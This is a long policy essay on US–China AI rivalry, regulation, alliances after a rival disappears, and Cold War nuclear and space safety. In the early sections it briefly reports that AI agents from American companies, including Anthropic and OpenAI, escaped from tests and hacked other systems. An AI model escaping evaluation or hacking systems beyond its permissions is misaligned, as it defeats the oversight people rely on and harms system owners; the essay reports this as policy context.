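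Rivalry has more clearly shaped what the two governments agreed. They have gone furthest where cooperation puts them at the least disadvantage in the race. A warning about an accident reveals little about how to build a better model, whereas joint safety research or shared testing methods might reveal more. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as vital to global competition, which makes strong joint action difficult.

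Strict reporting rules might also burden the two sides unequally. American companies have disclosed most of the known cases of agents escaping from tests, so a duty to report every such case would probably require the United States to reveal more than China, at least at first. This may help explain why someone in China would want strict rules and why an American president who values his country's lead would not. This imbalance also gives companies a reason to disclose less.

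Trump's refusal counts against Anthropic's expectation that a large American lead would help safety talks, because he cited that lead as his reason for not cooperating. Another president might use the lead differently. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues more broadly that the harder each side seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. She wants the two countries to exchange incident reports and evaluation methods.

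Other analysts would protect the talks by narrowing their scope. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit them to technical matters such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and leave export controls out. They want delegations to include technical experts as well as senior officials. The Carnegie Endowment likewise rejects any deal in which the United States would relax chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. In November, a new chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting did not prevent an agreement on military AI, which gives this approach some support. But a dialogue that avoids every subject on which the two countries compete will do little to slow their race.

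### The race as a reason for having fewer rules

Sceptics think the race explains less about policy than politicians claim. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early version of this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which distinguishes the dangers of talking about a race, having one, and somebody winning it. They argue that talk alone can do harm, because people who believe they are in a race stop deliberating about how to develop the technology well, and because each side's talk may persuade the other to start racing.

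Law professors Arbel and Tokson develop the case for 2026. They accept that an American lead in AI has some value. But if there is no finish line, a country gains and loses that lead by degrees, as in any other industry. Governments normally weigh such advantages against the harm from accidents, as they do with medicines and cars. Arbel and Tokson argue that calling the contest a race makes it seem that any delay could lose everything, so officials need not weigh the two. They argue that the only lasting way to win would be to conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research or force it into permanent submission.

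They also argue that one developer's success shows its competitors what works. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems step by step before answering. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek produced its own version four months later. Some technologies are much harder to copy. A few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking equipment for decades, because these depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down.

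The 2025 campaign for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws is the best evidence that the race with China sometimes serves as an excuse for avoiding regulation. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade body who called the moratorium "important in the race against China". But it would also have stopped many rules that have no effect on how fast a laboratory can train a model. If fear of China were the real reason for avoiding regulation, we would expect people to cite it mainly against rules that would slow frontier development. This evidence concerns particular campaigners and does not show that everyone who cites China is insincere.

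One weakness in the argument about the finish line is that a temporary lead can be very valuable if the leader can do lasting damage in the meantime. A country that gained powerful hacking tools six months before its rivals could use them without winning a race. A lead could also last if AI sped up its own development. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because technologies usually run into diminishing returns, and shortages of hardware and electricity would give competitors time to catch up. METR later found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, which makes the possibility harder to dismiss. But competitors can use AI in their research too, so the finding does not show that the leader would keep pulling away.

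The argument that state laws help China may be true even though the AI companies that oppose those laws would profit from a moratorium on them. To judge it, we need to know how much a particular rule would reduce the lead over China. Some precautions would reduce it very little, as Lifland's estimate for a postponed training run suggests. A politician who rejects such a rule because of China has a weak argument, whether or not he believes it. The argument is stronger against a long pause by one country.

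The sceptics' reasoning is compatible with controls on chips, which spread less easily than ideas. Arbel and Tokson themselves suggest that the most sustainable lead would come from chip design, advanced chipmaking, data centres and electricity. They oppose using the race as a reason to skip the ordinary assessment of domestic safety rules.

### Europe and other comparisons

No developer in the European Union is level with the American leaders, so the EU has less of a lead to lose and fewer powerful AI companies to please. It also has binding rules in its AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers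 3%*, 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, after both had disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, which would leave the Commission without power over it.

This fits the idea that competition makes governments lenient and the sceptical view equally well, because a government without a leading developer has neither a lead to protect nor a leading developer lobbying it. We therefore cannot determine whether American officials are responding to China or to American companies by comparing Brussels with Washington.

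Other governments separate the two explanations a little better.

| Government | Home to leading developers? | In strategic competition over AI? | Rules for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Yes | Yes | Mostly voluntary on safety |
| California | Yes | Not directly | Binding: safety plans and incident reports |
| China | Yes | Yes | Binding: security assessments for many public services |
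| European Union | No | Less directly | Binding: evaluations, fines and limits on market access |

California's 2025 law on frontier AI shows that a government can regulate leading developers on its own territory. The law may have been easier to pass because nobody expects California to defend the country against China, but the state also has a Democratic legislature and often regulates before Washington does. Since 2023, China has required security assessments for generative AI services that could influence public opinion, so a country can compete hard and still impose rules. The assessments protect the Communist Party's control over information as well as public safety, which supports Thorbecke's view that the party's own interests account for much of China's AI policy.

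The hope of catching up can evidently make a government less keen on AI rules, even when it has no lead to defend. In November 2023, Reuters reported that France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the large models that underlie many AI products and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had a promising developer in Mistral, as did Germany in Aleph Alpha. The EU adopted binding rules anyway, but in 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the EU's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, as part of a plan to simplify regulation and make European companies more competitive.

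Europe also had reasons to regulate that have little to do with the race. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT made general-purpose AI a major political issue. The EU already regulated products from toys to medical devices, and common rules prevent each member country from writing its own. Foreign companies bear many of the costs of regulating the most capable models.

Comparing two American presidents avoids some of these differences between places. Biden and Trump both faced China as a rival, and both restricted its access to advanced chips, though Trump relaxed some of the limits for a time. But Biden made AI companies report safety information, and Trump ended that requirement within days of taking office. Rivalry is therefore a good explanation for the chip restrictions, but domestic politics better explains why the two presidents differed on reporting. The comparison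 is less reliable for 2026, because Chinese models have become stronger since Biden left office and Trump may feel more pressure from them than Biden did.

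## What states and alliances did after a rival disappeared

The AI rivalry has not ended, but other rivalries have. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States still had the alliances and armed forces it had maintained mainly to oppose it, and had much more freedom to act abroad. Many other things changed in the same years, so in each case we have to ask how much of what followed was due to the rival's disappearance.

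### Why allies might part

An alliance is a commitment by two or more states to support each other militarily against an outsider. Members give up some of their freedom to act alone, and Walt (1997), in *Why Alliances Endure or Collapse*, argues that they do so mainly because they feel threatened. In his balance-of-threat theory, a state looks more threatening if it is powerful, nearby, well equipped to attack and apparently hostile. If that state becomes weaker or friendlier, the states allied against it have less reason to stay together.

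Winning can also make allies afraid of each other. Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece beat Turkey together in 1913 and were at war among themselves within weeks. *Is There Life After Victory?*, a 1990s essay in The National Interest, asks, "How will yesterday's comrade-in-arm use his unshackled power tomorrow?" America's allies might ask the same about the United States if it beat China to superintelligence.

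Walt thinks an alliance can outlast the danger that created it. A dominant member may reward the others for staying or punish them for leaving. Officials who have built their careers on the alliance may defend it. The members may have similar political systems, or joint organisations that they can use for other purposes. With so many possible reasons, the theory could fit almost any outcome, so it is more useful to ask which of these features the surviving alliances had and the others lacked.

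### Three coalitions that came apart

In March 1814 Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia promised to remain allied against France for twenty years. They defeated Napoleon within weeks. By January 1815 they were close to fighting over Poland and Saxony, and Britain and Austria had signed a secret treaty with France against Prussia and Russia. The four settled that quarrel in February. When Napoleon escaped from exile and retook power in March, they joined forces again at once.

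Few historical cases come this close to an experiment in which a threat is removed and then restored. The episode fits Walt's theory well, although the allies had already compromised before the threat returned, and they had quarrelled partly because victory gave them land to divide. They kept the alliance after Waterloo and admitted France in 1818. By then the continental rulers feared revolution more than the French army, and suppressing it became the alliance's new purpose. Britain was less eager to crush revolutions in other countries and had distanced itself from the alliance by the early 1820s.

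The Soviet Union fought Germany alongside Britain and the United States from 1941, but its partnership with the Americans lasted only a few months after victory, as The National Interest notes. The loss of the common enemy was one cause among several. Germany's collapse left Soviet and Western armies facing each other in the middle of Europe with no lasting agreement about who should govern there, and the United States had just acquired the atomic bomb. Britain and the United States had lost the same enemy but stayed close. They had similar political systems and soon had a new common opponent in the Soviet Union.

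The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance in eastern Europe, dissolved in July 1991, although its official enemy, NATO, still existed. Moscow was no longer willing to use force against its allies as it had in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. When it became clear that Mikhail Gorbachev would not send troops, the communist governments fell, and their successors wanted to leave. The pact's end is therefore better evidence about alliances that depend on coercion than about alliances that lose an enemy. If a country that dominated AI controlled its partners mainly by threatening to cut off their computing power, they would probably leave as soon as they could do without it.

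### How NATO outlived the Soviet Union

NATO, the American-led alliance in Europe and North America, grew, although many scholars had expected it to dissolve too. According to *The Reinvention of NATO*, from the Indian think tank ORF, the alliance had 16 members in 1990 and 26 after the enlargements that followed, and it first went to war in 1999, a decade after the Cold War. It now has 32 members.

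McCalla argues in *NATO's persistence after the cold war* (1996) that theories based on power and threat explain why NATO began, but have trouble explaining why it continued. Organisations try hard to survive, but this doesn't fully explain it either, because NATO lasts only as long as its member governments want it to. McCalla therefore turns to theories of international institutions, which hold that governments keep old rules and organisations because maintaining them is easier than building new ones.

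Wallander (2000), in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, finds this explanation incomplete, because the Warsaw Pact had also been costly to build. She argues that an alliance's chances of survival depend on the kind of assets it has, which include rules and procedures as well as forces. Some assets are specific to one enemy or place, and others are general. A naval base in the western Pacific is useful after the Cold War only if there is a new problem nearby, such as China, whereas an aircraft carrier can sail to problems elsewhere.

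NATO had some assets designed for the Soviet threat and others that could serve more general purposes. Its short-range nuclear weapons and the troops massed in West Germany were meant to stop a Soviet invasion. Its council, where governments settled their disagreements, could discuss any crisis, and its joint military headquarters could plan many kinds of operation. NATO also had ways to manage distrust among its members. For example, West Germany had agreed not to create its own general staff, which made its rearmament less alarming to its neighbours.

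If Wallander is right, NATO should have given up the first kind of asset after 1991 and found new uses for the rest, and it largely did. The United States cut its troops in Europe from 325,000 to 100,000, and European members cut theirs by more than 500,000. NATO reduced its short-range nuclear weapons in Europe by 80%. It kept 70–90% of its units ready to fight within two days in 1990, but only 35–60% ready within thirty days by 1999.

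The surviving parts of NATO adapted slowly. When war broke out in Bosnia in 1992, the alliance had only practised defending its members, and their governments were reluctant to get involved. But its joint headquarters could plan the air strikes of 1994 and 1995 and the peacekeeping force that followed, which neither the United Nations nor any other European organisation was equipped to do. One official told Wallander that without decades of work to make equipment compatible, "the nozzles would not fit" when the allies tried to refuel.

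Much of Wallander's evidence about how this happened comes from interviews with fifteen American officials who worked on NATO's adaptation. They knew the details, but they are also the kind of people Walt means when he warns that an alliance produces its own advocates. The cuts in troops and weapons are better evidence because they do not depend on anyone's memory or loyalty.

Other explanations for NATO's survival are plausible. Duffield argues that enough external threats remained to help justify keeping the alliance. If so, the danger to the alliance had shrunk but not disappeared. Walt stresses that the United States still had the resources to lead it. Wallander replies that American power cannot fully explain NATO's survival, because the European Union also adapted well in the 1990s with little American help. Thies argues that older alliances often broke up because allies feared each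 other as future enemies, whereas NATO's members are nearly all democracies, which argue with one another but do not expect to fight.

In 1997 Walt forecast growing strain between NATO's members and warned that regular meetings could hide how far their interests had diverged. The forecast was partly right, since they split bitterly over the invasion of Iraq in 2003. NATO lasted more than twenty years without a neighbour as threatening as the Soviet Union. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the alliance had a threatening neighbour again, so its survival since 2014 is not evidence of what allies do when they feel safe.

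### What hundreds of alliances show

A few famous cases may be misleading. Leeds and Savun (2006) examined 304 alliances between pairs of states, formed between 1816 and 1989, in their working paper *Premature Alliance Termination*. Of these, 105 ended because a member broke the terms, 75 because the members negotiated different obligations, and 33 because a member lost its independence. Another 47 ended on schedule, and the other 44 were still in force or had been replaced by a new treaty with the same main obligations.

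Leeds and Savun estimated how various changes and features affected the risk that an alliance would end early, meaning that a member broke it or the members renegotiated its main obligations.

| Change since the alliance began, or feature of it | Effect on risk |
|---|---|
| A member's share of world power changed by more than 10% | Early ending 88% more likely |
| A member's domestic political institutions changed | Early ending 53% more likely |
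| The outside threat to a member fell by more than 30% | Early ending 62% more likely |
| The members were democracies | Violation 55% less likely |
| One member was a major power and the other was not | Violation 59% less likely |
| The treaty also covered non-military cooperation | Violation 62% less likely |

If an alliance had a 5% chance of ending early in a given year, a fall in threat would raise this to about 8%. Most alliances in that position would still last another year. When Leeds and Savun used cut-offs other than 30%, the effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. The summary of the published version, *Terminating Alliances* (2007), lists shifts in power, political change and new outside alliances as causes of broken agreements, but not a fall in threat.

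Threats may still matter. Leeds and Savun measured them by adding up the power of neighbours and major powers that were not a state's allies and had different foreign policies, which is only a rough guide to what its leaders feared. They also classed alliances that had achieved their aim and expired on schedule as not having ended early, so some of the clearest cases of allies parting after victory may count as evidence against the effect.

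The results give less support to the idea that organisation preserves alliances. Alliances whose treaties called for close military coordination in peacetime were more likely to end in violation. Bennett (1997), in *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984*, studied 207 alliances and found that they became more likely to dissolve the longer they lasted. We would expect the opposite if habits and joint institutions steadily bound allies together.

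NATO may be unusual, but a promise to coordinate, which Leeds and Savun measured, is also different from a working headquarters. NATO's organisation took decades to build, whereas Syria and Libya's 1980 agreement to merge their armed forces completely soon failed because they could not agree on how to do it.

Alliances can also change without ending. *Holding Hands While Parting Ways*, a study of two-member alliances from 1945 to 2001, found that a dissatisfied member could push its ally into changing the terms by publicly asking for new ones. NATO survived after 1991 in a changed form. As the danger receded, the allies cut what they had needed only against the Soviet Union and kept what was useful for other purposes.

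### Stronger states and obedient armies

The political scientist Michael Desch (1996) argued in *War and strong states, peace and weak states?* that a foreign rival also affects how a state works internally. He held that the two world wars and the Cold War made states larger in scope and more cohesive. He called the period after 1991 a "threat trough" and predicted that some states would disintegrate, while many others would stop growing or shrink a little.

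Some of Desch's predictions came true. American military spending fell from about 6% of national output in the mid-1980s to about 3% at the end of the 1990s. The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia had already broken up when Desch published his article, so their break-ups don't count as successful predictions. Communist rule had also ended in all three, and the Soviet break-up was one of the causes of the calmer world Desch described. Germany, meanwhile, reunited. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government quickly expanded its surveillance powers against an enemy far weaker than the Soviet Union, which suggests that a government that has lost one rival may not need another of the same size to justify such powers.

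In his later book *Civilian Control of the Military*, Desch (1999) argues that civilians find their armed forces easiest to control when the main danger is external, because a foreign threat tends to unite civilian leaders and turn soldiers' attention abroad. Harold Lasswell had argued the opposite in 1941, that constant danger would hand power to "specialists on violence". Desch finds that control is hardest when the main danger is internal, because the army is then drawn into politics. If there is little danger of either kind, as in the United States after 1991, the outcome depends more on other things, such as whether the army has a mission that keeps it focused abroad.

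Desch measures civilian control by who gets their way when civilian and military leaders disagree. He concludes that it weakened in both the United States and Russia after the Cold War, although he saw little danger of a coup in either. In 1993, for example, President Bill Clinton tried to end the ban on gay people serving in the US armed forces. The military chiefs objected, and Clinton accepted a rule that let gay people serve only if they kept their sexuality secret. Desch thinks compromises often conceal a victory for one side, and by that standard the chiefs largely won.

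But Congress also opposed Clinton, so this was partly a dispute among civilians. A 1986 law had also strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, and Colin Powell, who was unusually popular, held the post from 1989. Clinton had never served in the armed forces and had poor relations with them. Desch considers such explanations insufficient because they do not explain why these leaders and institutions appeared when they did. The loss of a rival is an even less convincing explanation for Russia, where the state had just collapsed and the army was short of money.

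White (2016), in *Crises and Crisis Generations*, challenges the theory more directly. He argues that a history of acute international crises keeps soldiers out of politics, but living under constant threat does not. If so, the armed forces of a country with a permanent rival but no recent crisis could be as political as those of a country with no rival. The research on territorial threats described earlier also suggests that a standing danger can weaken restraints on power.

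Even if Desch is right, civilian control limits only the soldiers. A president whose generals always obey can use them for good or bad purposes, and a foreign threat that made them more obedient would not restrain the president. For AI, the comparable question would be whether a government can make a developer follow its orders, and even if it can, someone would still have to restrain the government.

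### What the winner did with its freedom

A rival's disappearance affects the winner's own alliances and armies, but weaker countries outside the winner's side may have more to fear. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet Union threatened to send troops to help Egypt. The United States put its forces on alert but also pressed Israel to stop fighting. In November 1990, however, the Soviet Union voted at the United Nations to let an American-led coalition use force against Iraq, which the Soviets had armed for years.

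Political scientists call a world in which one state is far stronger than any other unipolar, and they disagree about whether it is peaceful. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that it is, because no state fights the strongest one for first place without a realistic chance of winning, and the other major powers have less reason to compete with one another. Nuno Monteiro accepted in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that unipolarity rules out war between great powers, but expected many smaller wars. A weak state on bad terms with the dominant one has no great power to protect it, so it may try to get nuclear weapons, and the dominant state may attack to prevent this.

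Monteiro calculated that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the end of the Cold War. All but two of those years, though, came after September 2001, so a terrorist attack contributed to the wars at least as much as the absence of the Soviet Union did. Both authors can be right, because one mainly discusses wars between the strongest states and the other mainly discusses wars against weak ones.

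Sidita Kushi and Monica Duffy Toft introduced the Military Intervention Project, a Tufts University dataset, in 2022. It records nearly 400 American interventions between 1776 and 2019. Half took place after 1950, and more than a quarter after the Cold War. The average was about three and a half a year after 1991, up from fewer than two and a half a year between 1950 and 1991.

These numbers depend on what counts as an intervention. The project includes threats and displays of force as well as attacks, so the total would rise if American presidents sent warships more readily, even without attacking more readily. A dataset from RAND, an American research organisation, leaves out small deployments and contains only 145 interventions between 1898 and 2016. Minor incidents may also be easier to find in recent records than in old ones.

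The United States used or threatened force more often once it had no equal, but this does not show that the world was safer while it had one. The number of interventions does not measure the harm they did. The wars in Korea and Vietnam, which the United States fought because of its rivalry with the communist powers, killed millions of people, including more than ten times as many American soldiers as died in Iraq and Afghanistan. Civil wars in Yugoslavia and Somalia, more accurate weapons and a Security Council that could agree more often also made intervention more likely after 1991.

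#### Aid with conditions

The winner's new freedom sometimes helped people whom the rivalry had harmed. Earlier research had found that sub-Saharan African countries that received more Western aid between 1975 and 1997 became slightly more democratic. In *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (2004), Thad Dunning divided that period in two and found this relationship only after 1986, when the Soviet Union was withdrawing from Africa.

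His explanation is that Western governments previously could not credibly threaten to cut off aid. A ruler who faced demands for elections could turn to Moscow, and Western governments were unwilling to lose an ally. Later they could insist, as in November 1991, when donors suspended new aid to Kenya and President Daniel arap Moi agreed within weeks to legalise opposition parties.

African governments faced other pressures besides the Soviet retreat. They were short of money, their citizens were demanding elections, and one-party rule had lost much of its prestige after the revolutions in eastern Europe. A study of World Bank loans by Diego Hernandez (2017) helps here because it covers a period when these governments again had an alternative source of aid. The bank attached fewer conditions to its loans to African countries that were also receiving aid from China.

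During the Cold War, having a second superpower to turn to protected African rulers, often at the expense of the people they ruled. This complicates the argument that a rival protects the weak by giving them an alternative. A government that can choose between American and Chinese AI may likewise be free to refuse American conditions, including any that would protect its citizens from surveillance.

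#### Victors that accept limits

A victor may also limit its own power. G. John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that this can be in its interest. After winning a great war, a country knows that its advantage will not last forever. Weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them, and controlling them by force would be expensive. It can instead offer to accept rules and give them a say if they accept its leadership. If the resulting institutions last, the victor still benefits from them after it weakens. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make this offer more convincingly, because other countries can see how they reach decisions and can lobby them.

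Ikenberry's best example is the United States after 1945, which helped to create the United Nations, the World Bank and NATO. It had defeated Germany and Japan but soon faced the Soviet Union, so this is not a clear case of a victor restraining itself without a rival. The Americans had planned the first two institutions before the Cold War began, which supports his argument, but they joined NATO because of the Soviet threat.

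The years after 1991 are a better test, and the record is mixed. The United States helped found the World Trade Organization, whose judges went on to rule against it, and it kept the institutions it already had. But it stayed out of the International Criminal Court, left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and invaded Iraq in 2003 without the approval of the Security Council. It accepted limits on its trade policy more readily than limits on its armed forces, where other countries had little to offer in return. A country that led the world in AI would find Ikenberry's bargain attractive only as long as it needed other countries' cooperation, or expected to need it later.

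### Who would stay in the chip coalition

The United States leads Pax Silica, a coalition the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and the United Arab Emirates and Qatar joined in January 2026. Under American pressure, Japan and the Netherlands have also restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China since 2023. These arrangements are not military alliances, so the statistics on treaties apply only loosely, but Wallander's distinction between specific and general assets is still useful.

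Export controls are specific to China, and the members would probably drop them first if China ceased to be a threat, because the controls cost them money. China accounted for more than a third of 2024 machine sales at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking equipment, and the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories there. Arrangements for sharing information about shortages, investing in mines or agreeing on technical standards would still be useful, since an earthquake or a war could also interrupt supplies.

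The members' other reasons for working with the United States differ. Japan has a territorial dispute with China that would continue even if China fell far behind in AI, so it would probably stay. South Korea would still want American protection from North Korea, and the Netherlands and Britain would still want protection from Russia. Those three might remain close allies of the United States but insist on selling to China again.

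Taiwan depends on American support because China claims the island and threatens to take it. It would need that support as long as the threat of invasion remained, whatever happened in AI. If the threat ended, Taiwan would need less American protection, but its leading chipmaker, TSMC, would still earn most of its revenue from American customers.

The Gulf states have the weakest strategic reason to belong, since they joined largely to obtain American chips and investment and have good relations with Beijing. They would have strong reason to stay as long as they kept receiving chips. But if China could no longer supply advanced AI, Washington would have less need to offer them good terms, just as Western donors could demand more of African governments after Moscow withdrew. The Dutch would be in a stronger position because American companies cannot make the most advanced chips without ASML's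 machines.

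## Nuclear and space safety after the Cold War

Dangerous technologies, like alliances, can outlast the rivalry that produced them. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States still had thousands of nuclear weapons, as well as NASA, the space agency it had founded in 1958 in response to the first Soviet satellite. Carelessness in either programme could kill people, and both later had failures that official investigators traced partly to the end of the Cold War. To judge whether the investigators were right, we need to know how careful the programmes were during the Cold War.

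### Armed bombers in the air

During the 1960s the US Air Force feared that Soviet missiles could destroy its bombers on the ground, so it kept some B-52s in the air around the clock with nuclear weapons aboard, in an operation called Chrome Dome. *The Perils of Chrome Dome*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, counts 25 accidents involving Air Force aircraft and nuclear weapons between 1950 and January 1968. Some happened on training or transport flights, but the article describes those on airborne alert as by far the most harrowing.

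In January 1961 a B-52 on alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two bombs fell to the ground. In January 1966 another B-52 collided with a tanker while refuelling above Palomares, Spain. Seven of the eleven crew died, and the conventional explosives in two of the bombs exploded on impact and scattered plutonium over the fields. The United States shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants home. Two years later a B-52 caught fire and crashed on sea ice near the American air base at Thule, Greenland, and the fire destroyed all four of its bombs.

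None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion, but accounts differ on how close Goldsboro came. Reese's *DoD nuclear mishaps*, a teaching document from the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, says safety devices kept the bombs from arming. The Center for Defense Information (CDI), a private research group, quotes the physicist Ralph Lapp, who said that only one switch had prevented an explosion.

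The need to be ready at short notice also made the bombs more hazardous. Crews had usually kept the nuclear material for early bombs in a separate capsule, so a crash could not set off a nuclear explosion. Later designs sealed the material inside the bomb. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, this made the weapons ready for use but increased the risk of contamination in an accident.

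But the rivalry also gave both sides a reason to be careful, because an accidental explosion could look like an attack. In 1962 a senior Pentagon official, John McNaughton, said publicly that he could not rule out such an accident starting a nuclear war. CDI reports that after Goldsboro the United States added many new safety devices to its weapons and encouraged the Soviets to do the same. Reese describes a later design with "strong links", switches that close only when they receive a unique signal, and "weak links", parts the detonator cannot work without. A fire or crash should destroy the weak links before it can force the switches closed.

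A few days after the Thule crash, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara ordered nuclear weapons off the aircraft on alert. Reese attributes the end of the airborne alert operation to the accidents, the rising cost, and the arrival of long-range missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. The Soviet Union was still as much of a rival, but the Air Force now had a safer way to deter it.

The Pentagon's list, which CDI reproduces with notes, contains 32 nuclear weapon accidents up to 1980. Thirty of them happened in the 18 years up to and including Thule, and only two in the following 12. The list leaves out all 125 accidents that the Air Force recorded at Titan II missile sites between 1975 and 1979. Even so, it suggests that the largest improvement in the handling of nuclear weapons came more than twenty years before the rivalry ended.

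### The Apollo 1 fire

NASA was also in a hurry, because in 1961 President John F. Kennedy had told it to land people on the Moon by the end of the decade. On 27 January 1967, a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at high pressure, in which ordinary materials burn fiercely. The crew could not open the hatch because it opened inwards, against the pressure. Because the rocket contained no fuel, managers had not classed the test as hazardous. Gene Kranz, a flight director, later recalled telling his staff that they had been "too gung ho about the schedule".

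Three months later the Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1, although every uncrewed test flight of the new spacecraft had suffered serious faults. Its parachute failed, and the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died.

These deaths fit the view that racing makes people careless, but NASA then stopped flying astronauts for 20 months. It redesigned the hatch, removed flammable materials and changed the air in the cabin at launch, and it still reached the Moon in July 1969. The delay set NASA back less in the race than it might have feared, because the Soviets had grounded their own crews for a year and a half. NASA could also afford the repairs, since at its peak during Apollo it received almost 4% of the federal budget, compared with 1% or less since the early 1970s.

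### What became safer in 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its land-based short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and remove such weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took 450 long-range missiles off alert, along with the bombers whose crews had been waiting on the ground, ready to leave within minutes. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals and took 503 Soviet missiles off alert. Neither leader waited for a treaty or inspections. The American cuts alone meant destroying about 2,000 nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads.

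The Soviet Union still existed, but a failed coup in August had left it close to collapse. This gave Bush two reasons to act quickly, since he had less to fear from a Soviet attack and more to fear from Soviet officers losing control of their weapons.

The second fear led Congress in late 1991 to allow the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million on helping to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The programme, known as Nunn-Lugar after the two senators who proposed it, helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads over the next two decades. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had given up all the nuclear weapons on their territory by 1996. NASA also spent at least $650 million on Russian space hardware and services, partly to discourage the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles.

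The United States also planned to cut its deployed long-range warheads from more than 9,000 in the late 1980s to no more than 2,200 by 2012. With fewer weapons and no bombers on alert, crews had fewer chances to have an accident.

### Six missiles that nobody checked

In August 2007 the Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot air base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The missiles hung in groups of six on racks called pylons, and staff were supposed to remove the nuclear warheads before each move. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, explained the error in its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008). Minot's staff replaced one of the two pylons they had planned to send but did not update the crews' daily paperwork, which still listed a pylon whose missiles had nuclear warheads in them.

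Four groups should have noticed the nuclear warheads: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the pylons, the ground chief who accepted them and the crew of the B-52. The first three did not check properly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, an officer from the aircraft then inspected only one of the two pylons, which happened to be the one without nuclear warheads. The B-52 flew to Barksdale with six warheads under a wing. They sat on the tarmac for nine hours until a crew followed the procedure and found them.

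The Defense Science Board found that the safeguards had weakened gradually. The Air Force had stopped requiring crews to sign for each bomber weapon by serial number whenever it changed hands. Staff at Minot now marked harmless missiles with a single sheet of paper instead of surrounding them with placards and orange cones. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes and finished before any other work began, but the towing crew had started hitching up the trailer during the check to save time.

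In another error, the Air Force sent Taiwan four nose assemblies for nuclear missiles in 2006 instead of helicopter batteries, and did not get the assemblies back until March 2008. Arms Control Today notes that the Air Force's top military and civilian leaders lost their jobs.

### What the Schlesinger task force blamed

Defence Secretary Robert Gates then appointed a task force under James Schlesinger, who had been defence secretary in the 1970s. Its *Report of the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons* (2008) describes a serious decline in attention, expertise and discipline since the end of the Cold War. In 1992 the Air Force had dissolved Strategic Air Command, which had run its nuclear bombers and missiles, and divided its work among commands with other priorities. That year ten of a bomber crew's twelve training flights were for nuclear missions, but by 2006 new crews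 commonly arrived at their units qualified only for conventional missions. Surprise inspections had almost disappeared. After base closures in 1995, the Air Force had also begun to manage about 12,000 nuclear-related items as ordinary supplies, including the type of part it later sent to Taiwan.

Spending on strategic forces fell by about 65% after inflation between 1990 and 2007. The planned cut in warheads was larger, at about 75%, but the number of different types of aircraft, missiles and other delivery systems fell by only 35%, and each remaining type still needed its own trained crews, spare parts and procedures. Between 2000 and 2007, bomber navigators with nuclear experience were promoted less often than their colleagues, which gave ambitious officers a reason to specialise in something else.

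The task force and the Defense Science Board had their own biases. Schlesinger had run the Pentagon during the Cold War, and Larry Welch, who chaired the Board's study, had led Strategic Air Command. Both were likely to remember the old system fondly. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticizes the task force for mixing sensible repairs with proposals that had more to do with promoting nuclear weapons. The Cold War also had worse accidents than the Minot error, which injured nobody and contaminated nothing. People died in several of the accidents of the 1950s and 1960s.

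But the details of the missed checks do not depend on anyone's nostalgia, and others had predicted the decline. The Defense Science Board quotes a warning from 1995 that the remaining pool of experienced people would be "short lived" unless the Air Force renewed it. Advisers repeated the concern in 1998 and 2006. Senior officials seemed to welcome these reports but carried out few of the recommendations with lasting effect.

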